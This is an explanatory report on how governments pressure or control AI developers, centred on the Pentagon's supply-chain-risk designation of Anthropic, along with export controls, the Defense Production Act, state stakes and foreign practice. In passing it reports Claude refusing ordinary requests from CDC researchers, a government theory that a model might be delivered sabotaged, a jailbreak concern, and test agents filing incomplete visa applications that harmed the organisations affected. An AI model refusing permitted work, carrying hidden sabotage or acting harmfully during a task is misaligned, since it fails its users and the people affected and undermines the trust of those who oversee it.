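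Anthropic could have lost much more than a $200 million contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about working with it, and Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Challenges under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The challenge to the other designation, and to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, went to Judge Rita Lin in California.

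### Why did the two courts disagree?

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
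| Hostile intent | Needed | Not needed |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No link between the speech and the exclusion |
| Due process | Violated | Not violated |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert attacks, such as malicious code hidden in a component. She wrote that a company openly insisting on contract terms isn't an adversary, even if the Pentagon finds it stubborn. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth never told Congress which milder measures he had considered. The rules assign the risk assessment to the Pentagon's intelligence chief, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

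The government's account of the danger also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive already sabotaged. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

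On its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without them. Lin found plenty of evidence of motive, including Michael's written statement that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused silently. But the two restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. The record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk before the argument became public.

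According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges had already declined in April to urgently suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchasing during a war.

In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive. The key word was "manipulate". According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whether or not its reasons are good. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic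 has "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the other statute.

The majority then decided that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had brought up the terms of use in connection with a possible military operation. The California record makes the first incident look fairly minor. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

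Differences in the statutes' wording explain why the courts ruled differently on supply-chain risk, but not why they ruled differently on free speech, since both applied the First Amendment to much the same events. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's public advocacy.

One possible reason is that Lin also judged Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which attacked the company's ideology, whereas the D.C. Circuit judged only the formal exclusion. The refusal of a contract term explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It explains the designation less well, because the Pentagon could have accepted Amodei's offer to help it switch suppliers.

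#### How far does the appeals ruling reach?

All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the D.C. Circuit majority's reading all of them manipulate their products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would also be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. In Anthropic's case, however, the court accepted those findings with little scrutiny and treated the lack of advance notice as harmless error.

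At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These worries about using a language model in a war are sensible, but they apply equally to the models that replaced Claude.

#### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush nominee, dissented from the ruling by two Trump nominees. She had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. In her view, the 2018 Act requires the same kind of malicious intent as section 3252, so Hegseth had no power to use it against Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that "otherwise manipulate" should mean something hostile because it comes at the end of a list of hostile acts.

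Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, by the same panel or by the full court. It complained that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government responded on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by then. Full-court rehearings are rare, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances.

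For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work on Pentagon contracts. Contractors can generally still use it for unrelated business, according to a legal alert on Mondaq. Other federal agencies can also buy it. The government has been inconsistent, since news reports in April said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

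### What did the other companies accept?

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement on 27 February. The full contracts with the eight new suppliers are secret, so the table is based on press reports, the Pentagon's description and excerpts that OpenAI published.

| Company | Date (2026) | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February, amended in March | All lawful purposes. The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI runs its own safety filters. |
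| Google | April | Any lawful government purpose. The parties don't intend the model for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google has no veto over lawful operations and must help adjust its filters on request. |
| SpaceX (xAI) | February, confirmed in May | All lawful uses, with no publicly known exceptions. |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection AI | May | "Lawful operational use", in the Pentagon's words. No contract text is public. |

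OpenAI said it had the same red lines as Anthropic, plus one against automating certain high-stakes decisions. But its limit on weapons depends on what law and policy already require, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that would apply even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change in policy wouldn't loosen the limit. Outsiders can't check this without the full text of the contract.

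Critics pointed out that the first version of OpenAI's limit on surveillance would have allowed the Pentagon to analyse data bought from brokers, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed. The March amendment rules out deliberately tracking Americans with such data. If the clause means what it appears to mean, the Pentagon gave OpenAI part of what it had refused to give Anthropic. But it includes the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", so the government might argue that the clause forbids nothing that was legal before.

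In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater", according to the court record. The memo later leaked to the press, and he apologised for its tone.

### What does "lawful" cover?

Lawful use can include fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main rule on them is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. An officer may exercise enough judgement by deciding when and where to release the weapon.

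Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before the armed forces field them. The weapons also need realistic testing and a legal review. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, such as those that defend a ship against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

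The directive is a department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress, although it must tell Congress about changes. The laws of war still apply to any weapon, and they require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons.

The law on surveillance has a different gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone-location records from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar information collected from apps, and agencies maintain that they can buy it without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did so. The National Security Agency has also confirmed that it buys some records of Americans' internet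 use. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict these purchases, but the Senate didn't take it up.

Cost used to limit what the government could do with this data. If an analyst needed one hour to profile one person from purchased records, profiling 100 million Americans would take 50,000 analysts a full year. A language model could do most of that work for a small fraction of the cost. This drop in cost is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim that the law is out of date, because each purchase may be legal even if Congress never considered the result.

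The Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide whether a planned use is legal, often in secret. People who suspect the government is watching them also find it hard to sue. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) list *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* among the ACLU's cases. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2013 because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their communications.

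### Do red lines bind without contract language?

A company's public statement of principle doesn't bind its customers, and the company can drop it, as Google did. A usage policy binds a customer who has agreed to it, but an any-lawful-use clause overrides it. So a red line generally needs to be in the contract if the company wants a court to enforce it. Even contract language can be weak. The reported wording of Google's contract includes a sentence about what the parties "intend", which may not forbid anything, especially alongside one that denies Google any veto.

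Even a clear prohibition is hard to enforce on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce its policy. This weakens Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power" over military operations. The limits would also have protected the public only if the Pentagon complied or somebody inside reported a violation.

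Technical limits don't rely on trust in the same way. If a developer trains a model to refuse forbidden requests, or runs its own filters, those requests may fail. OpenAI says it keeps control of its filters and has staff with security clearances who can watch how the Pentagon uses its models. But filters can't recognise every forbidden use, because a request to summarise location data looks much the same whether it concerns one foreign spy or a million Americans. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that builds in such limits also risks exclusion if the Pentagon objects to them.

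### Should the government or the supplier decide?

Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court majority's view that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Officials also know things that suppliers don't, such as an enemy's plans, and they can't run a war if each supplier has its own rules about how to fight it.

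People who support Anthropic's red lines might object to another company's refusals. In 2022 Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He may have had good reasons, but it is odd for one businessman to make such a decision in another country's war. As armed forces come to depend on AI, the companies that supply it could make more of these decisions.

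The argument for letting suppliers restrict use starts with their ordinary freedom not to sell. A restriction that both sides agree on in advance doesn't take a decision away from the government, which can reject the contract and buy elsewhere. Developers also know their models' weaknesses. Aircraft makers similarly tell the air force how much weight a plane can carry, without usurping civilian control. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about its models' limitations. It told the Pentagon that its proposals came from understanding how its models behave and not from second-guessing military expertise.

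Its objection to surveillance can't rest on that analogy, because Claude might be very good at surveillance. The better argument is that elected government includes Congress as well as the president. When technology makes an old law inadequate, officials who use the gap aren't necessarily doing what voters want. A supplier that declines to help gives Congress time to decide. The obvious reply is that Congress knew about the purchase of commercial data for years and didn't stop it, and that a company has no mandate to act in place of a legislature.

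The argument from democracy supports the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, which Lin also recognised, but it doesn't show that the government should be able to punish a company for refusing. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Anthropic also warned in its request for a rehearing that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If suppliers are afraid to describe their products' limits, the armed forces will also learn less about what can go wrong.

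A company's refusal has the most effect when no rival can match its product, and that is also when the government has the most reason to resist. Claude had no rivals on classified networks in February 2026, but it did by May. Anthropic could therefore keep Claude out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but it had little power to stop the Pentagon from using another company's model.

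## By what means can a state take control of a company's AI?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Switching suppliers doesn't help a government that wants one particular model, or wants to stop a company from releasing one. Governments have other means, from withholding a security clearance to seizing the company. The drastic measures give a government more control over a company, but the milder ones often matter more in practice because officials can use some of them overnight.

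### Buying power and security clearances

A government that buys AI can ask for special terms, but it can't force a company to sell. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis of a Trump directive on AI in national security describes the United States as one of the largest customers of a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". The government can still use competition between suppliers as leverage, as long as at least one of them will agree to its terms.

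Security clearances give officials a little more power, but only over companies that want classified work. A company needs a clearance to handle classified information, and so do its senior managers. Courts very rarely second-guess a refusal, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that these judgements belong to the executive. If a company has a foreign owner, the Pentagon can make the clearance conditional on the owner handing its voting rights to American citizens whom officials have approved.

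Some people have also worked for both the government and AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In June 2025 the Army Reserve swore in executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as part-time lieutenant colonels. They can pass on each side's concerns early, but they can't give the company orders on the government's behalf, and they may instead bring the company's views into government.

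### Export and investment controls

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had launched days earlier. The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

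Officials worried that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, might help people find software vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm describes the order as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Although an export control can formally restrict only what foreigners receive, this one also took the product away from American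 customers and gave officials a say in when it came back.

Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The export-control statute provides very little of that. It exempts most decisions from the court review that other agencies' decisions face, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Export controls also do little about models whose weights are already public, because they generally don't cover openly published software.

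The episode probably gave more force to a scheme that was supposed to be voluntary, because a company that has just seen a rival lose two products has good reason to wait for permission even if no law requires it. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government new models 30 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing, according to Breaking Defense (2026). His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying releases. Yet Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that, as of 2 July, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

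Investment controls let a state restrict who owns a company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and the president can block or reverse a deal. Courts can't review the president's decision, though an appeals court held in 2014 that the buyer must get notice and see the unclassified evidence. The government can use these controls to keep a foreign investor out of a frontier project or set conditions on the investment, but they give it no say over a project whose owners are all American.

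### Could the Defense Production Act force a company to retrain a model?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Congress wrote it for the Korean War and has renewed it many times. In September, Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that the act was due to expire in December 2026.

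The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers in the part of the Act that Hegseth probably had in mind when he threatened Anthropic:

- **Priority orders** put the government at the front of the queue. If Anthropic had too little computing capacity to serve both a bank and the Pentagon, it would have to serve the Pentagon first. The government uses this power routinely.
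- **Compelled contracts and allocation** go much further. The president can require a capable company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

The government's chances would depend on what it demanded. The first three rows of the table follow Rozenshtein, and the last two extend his reasoning.

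| Demand | For the government | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers | Routine use of the Act | Very little, if the company already sells the service |
| Sell the existing model without usage limits | The weights stay the same, and only the terms of sale change | The limits are part of the product, and no customer gets it without them |
| Retrain the model to refuse less | The Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology | A retrained model is a new product, and forcing a company to build it may violate free speech |
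| Hand over a finished model that the company is holding back | The model already exists | Companies can normally reject orders for items they don't supply |
| Release a model to the public | The allocation power has very broad wording | There is no defence order to put first, and a public release may do nothing for defence |

The Act is ambiguous about whether the government can make a company supply things it doesn't normally make. Some agencies have taken the view that it can, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The regulations let companies reject orders for items they don't supply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", as Rozenshtein puts it, so the government could try to remove that protection.

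The nearest precedent for forced retraining is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused to compel Apple's help, saying that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI was relying on a much weaker law than the DPA, which limits the comparison. Joel Dodge, an expert on industrial policy, says the government has never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considers unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*.

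The government could probably get priority access to an existing model, and might get it without contractual limits. It would find it much harder to defend forcing a company to retrain a model, and harder still to defend forcing a public release. Even if it won the power to force retraining, it would have trouble checking the result, since a company that retrains a model against its will has little reason to do it well.

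A company that disobeyed would risk criminal penalties, including up to a year in prison for the people responsible. Its lawyers would probably advise it to comply under protest and seek an emergency court order. The threat is therefore useful even if nobody carries it out. It failed against Anthropic, and the administration apparently dropped it in favour of the supply-chain-risk designation, according to Lawfare. The two measures would have been hard to combine, because one treats the company's technology as essential to national defence and the other as a danger.

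Trump has also said that the Act and other existing laws let him rein in dangerous AI. The Act's allocation power might let him divert chips from a training run to defence work, but no president has tried this on a frontier developer. In October, Trump used a different part of the Act to offer financial incentives for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

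### Shares and golden shares

A state can also control a company by owning shares in it, but only if those shares carry enough power. In August 2025 the US government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares at $20.47 each, according to Tom's Hardware. The stake cost about $8.9 billion. It made the government one of Intel's largest shareholders but gave it almost no formal control, because it came without a board seat and the government agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

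The US government had shown more power over Intel before it owned any shares. Two weeks before the government took its stake, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan went to the White House, kept his job and agreed to the deal.

A golden share gives the state a veto but little or no financial claim. The US government got one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. US Steel now needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, shift production abroad or close certain plants. Within three months, the administration had used the share to stop the company from winding down work at a mill in Illinois.

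A golden share in a frontier developer could similarly give the state a veto over the release of new models, the sale of the company or the transfer of weights abroad. The state couldn't use that veto to make engineers train a model they don't want to train. No American frontier developer is publicly known to have issued a golden share.

#### The 2026 proposals

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). By then the government owned shares in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing companies. It had often obtained them in return for federal money that originally came without that condition, according to *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026).

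Senator Bernie Sanders proposed far more in a bill he filed that month, which would put 50% of the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American an annual dividend of $1,000. The dividends would total about $340 billion a year, so the fund would have to earn nearly 5% a year after inflation to keep its value.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, according to The Next Web (2026), and the shares might go into a fund that distributes returns to citizens. OpenAI suggested that other AI companies give similar stakes, but it was unclear whether they would agree, according to GMA News' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports*.

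OpenAI's offer would give the state hardly any control, since the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors. Even the half stake in Sanders's bill might give it less control than it seems to. At Anthropic, all the Class A shareholders together would still lose most votes to the founders' company, so the bill would have to override the charter or give the fund special shares.

Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. In *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Techdirt editor Mike Masnick says he thinks the government is demanding a cut in exchange for not attacking the companies. He also asks what happens to the public's money if AI valuations fall. The timing gives his first point some support, since Tom's Hardware notes that the government had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 days before the Financial Times report.

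Owning a stake in a company can also influence the government's decisions. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, a paper gain of roughly $35 billion on the government's stake. If the government held a similar stake in OpenAI, holding back one of the company's models would reduce the value of that stake, while decisions against a rival would raise it.

### Seizure and the steel mills

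In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and two months later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

The majority held that the president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property, and that Truman had it from neither. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the standard framework for such cases. In his view, a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Truman's power was at its weakest because Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes.

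The original DPA let the president requisition property, but the government told the court the procedure was too slow. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A conscription law from the same period still allows the president to take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. The law refers to "articles or materials", and no court has decided whether a language model counts as either.

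A president who seized a frontier AI developer today without a new law would probably lose in court, unless judges interpreted an existing law broadly. Congress could authorize a seizure, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay fair compensation. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when it listed, more than the Pentagon's budget request for 2027.

The state could try to take only the model's weights, which might cost less and would certainly be quicker. But the model would become outdated within months. Improving it requires researchers, who can resign, and computing power, which Anthropic mostly rents from Google, Amazon and others.

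### Pressure without a legal order

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an intervention that did not rely on any of these powers. It reports that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on 12 November, after acknowledging an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but it had reinstated him by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to do so.

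Nvidia had also lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after Huang left, so the directors had a commercial reason to change their minds. But they knew that the company needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell its best chips in China, and it is hard to separate a president's advice from that need. Nvidia and AMD had already agreed in 2025 to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for licences.

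On 20 November, Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). A threat like this can change a company's plans before there is a rule the company could challenge in court.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). He had said he would model it on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). But it is a White House task force, while the Space Force is a branch of the armed forces that Congress created and funds.

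Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in the Anthropic dispute. Under its charter, the force must review AI's risks, examine how companies report breaches and hacks, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

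The task force adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this began a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. At the meeting, the leaders commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of incidents.

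The task force has already given at least one instruction. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that, according to Clayton, the government immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. Clayton also said the task force was considering mandatory incident reports.

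The charter of Clayton's task force gives it no power of its own to stop a model, although Clayton calls the government "the cop on the beat". Its influence comes from the offices held by its leaders, who can together open investigations, steer defence contracts and reach the president. Trump also told Clayton to keep the United States ahead in AI, so Clayton may be reluctant to slow anyone down. According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to give the government explicit authority to halt catastrophically risky models.

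### How the Chinese state controls AI companies

China has the same kinds of power, but its officials face far fewer obstacles to using them. Most discussion focuses on four mechanisms.

**Special management shares** are China's version of the golden share. A state fund typically buys 1% of a subsidiary and gets the right to appoint a director, sometimes with a veto over certain decisions. In 2021, a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and filled one of its three board seats. A similar fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. These shares were mainly used to supervise news and video, and nobody has shown that they give officials influence over model training.

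**Party committees** are branches of the Communist Party inside companies. The party's constitution requires a branch wherever there are at least three party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. In state-owned companies, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private ones, it usually has no formal vote, and its role ranges from organising social events to passing on what officials want.

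**Military-civil fusion** is China's policy of sharing technology between the civilian sector and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and has chaired the commission that oversees it since 2017. It offers companies research money, easier licensing for defence work and access to military customers. It isn't a law that requires every company to work for the armed forces.

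**Legal duties to assist the state** are broader. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and security services. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the authorities requisition civilian property, with compensation, after a mobilisation order.

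The Chinese state also controls releases directly. Since August 2023, companies have needed a security assessment and a filing with the regulator to offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion, which include most chatbots. This gives Chinese officials a routine way to block releases, which American officials lack.

#### Are Chinese AI companies simply arms of the state?

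The best public evidence on military work comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards that China's armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies with no reported state ownership. About two-thirds of those companies had started since 2010.

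The three-quarters figure is a share of the repeat winners, not of the money awarded. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were still the leading individual winners. The armed forces also keep many contracts secret, and those probably go more often to the traditional suppliers.

The CSET findings show that China's army gets AI from private companies as well as state-owned ones. They also suggest that the private companies aren't simply following orders, since an army that could order any firm to build what it wanted would have less need to publish tenders and let hundreds of suppliers compete for them. Like Palantir, most of these companies seem to do defence work because it is profitable.

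DeepSeek's relationship with the Chinese state is harder to establish. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that the company had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and that its name appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records. The official did not publish the evidence. Reuters later found procurement notices that mention DeepSeek, and the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's models. This shows that the armed forces use the models, but not that DeepSeek helped them, because anyone can download the weights the company publishes.

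There is better evidence that the state restricts and steers DeepSeek. News organisations reported in 2025 that some of its staff had to hand in their passports, and that officials encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei chips. According to the Financial Times, the training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while still trying to run the model on Huawei's. DeepSeek apparently had to try training on Huawei chips, but could tell officials that the attempt had failed.

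The US government has also been inconsistent about how military these companies are. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 150,000 advanced chips to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, though none had shipped by then. Lau and colleagues point out that both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

Chinese AI companies act much like private businesses until the state takes an interest, and then they have almost no way to refuse. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. In 2021 they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it had listed in New York. Officials didn't need special management shares to do either. Calling these companies "arms of the state" exaggerates how much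 officials direct them from day to day, but it is a fair warning about what would happen if Beijing urgently wanted a model.

### Gulf money and American chips

Gulf states have tried to gain a role in frontier AI by investing in the companies that develop it. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Saudi investors have backed xAI.

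These stakes give the funds little formal control, for the same reasons that Amazon and Google have little control over Anthropic. But investors can influence a company that expects to need them again. Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. In a memo that leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei told staff the company would now seek investment from the Gulf, though he was unhappy about enriching authoritarian rulers. He wanted the investors to hold purely financial stakes, and warned that the prospect of future investment gives them soft power.

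A government that hosts data centres has more direct leverage. OpenAI and its partners are building a large computing site in Abu Dhabi with G42, whose chairman also chairs MGX. If a developer keeps its weights on servers there, the local authorities could in principle cut off the electricity or seize the machines. Encryption and remote shutdown can reduce the risk of theft, but the developer would still lose the use of those machines.

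The United States has so far had more leverage, because the data centres need American chips, which require export licences. Under US pressure, G42 removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. If Trump's threat against data centres abroad becomes policy, it would show again that the US government can overrule both the Gulf investors and the American companies they work with.

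Gulf states hardly need a way to take control of their domestic AI companies. Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to a sovereign wealth fund that the crown prince chairs, so the state already chooses the company's management.

### Public computing and defence work in Europe

European governments mostly try to gain influence by supplying computing power. The EU and its member states share the cost of supercomputers such as JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and have selected 19 "AI factories" that give researchers and start-ups access to such machines. The European Commission also wants to support up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and has proposed a €20 billion fund for them.

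A public computing centre can set conditions for its users, such as publishing their results, and can refuse projects it considers dangerous. It has no power over a company that buys its computing elsewhere, as all the leading developers do. The gigafactories might change this for smaller European companies, but private investors are supposed to pay for much of the construction and will presumably want a say in who uses them.

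Mistral, the leading European developer, is closest to becoming a national supplier. France's public investment bank owns a small stake in it. Under a January 2026 agreement, the French armed forces and several public research bodies can use Mistral's models and services on computers that France controls. Mistral has also worked with Helsing, a German defence company, on AI for military systems. France gains a supplier that no foreign government can easily cut off, though Mistral still depends on American chips.

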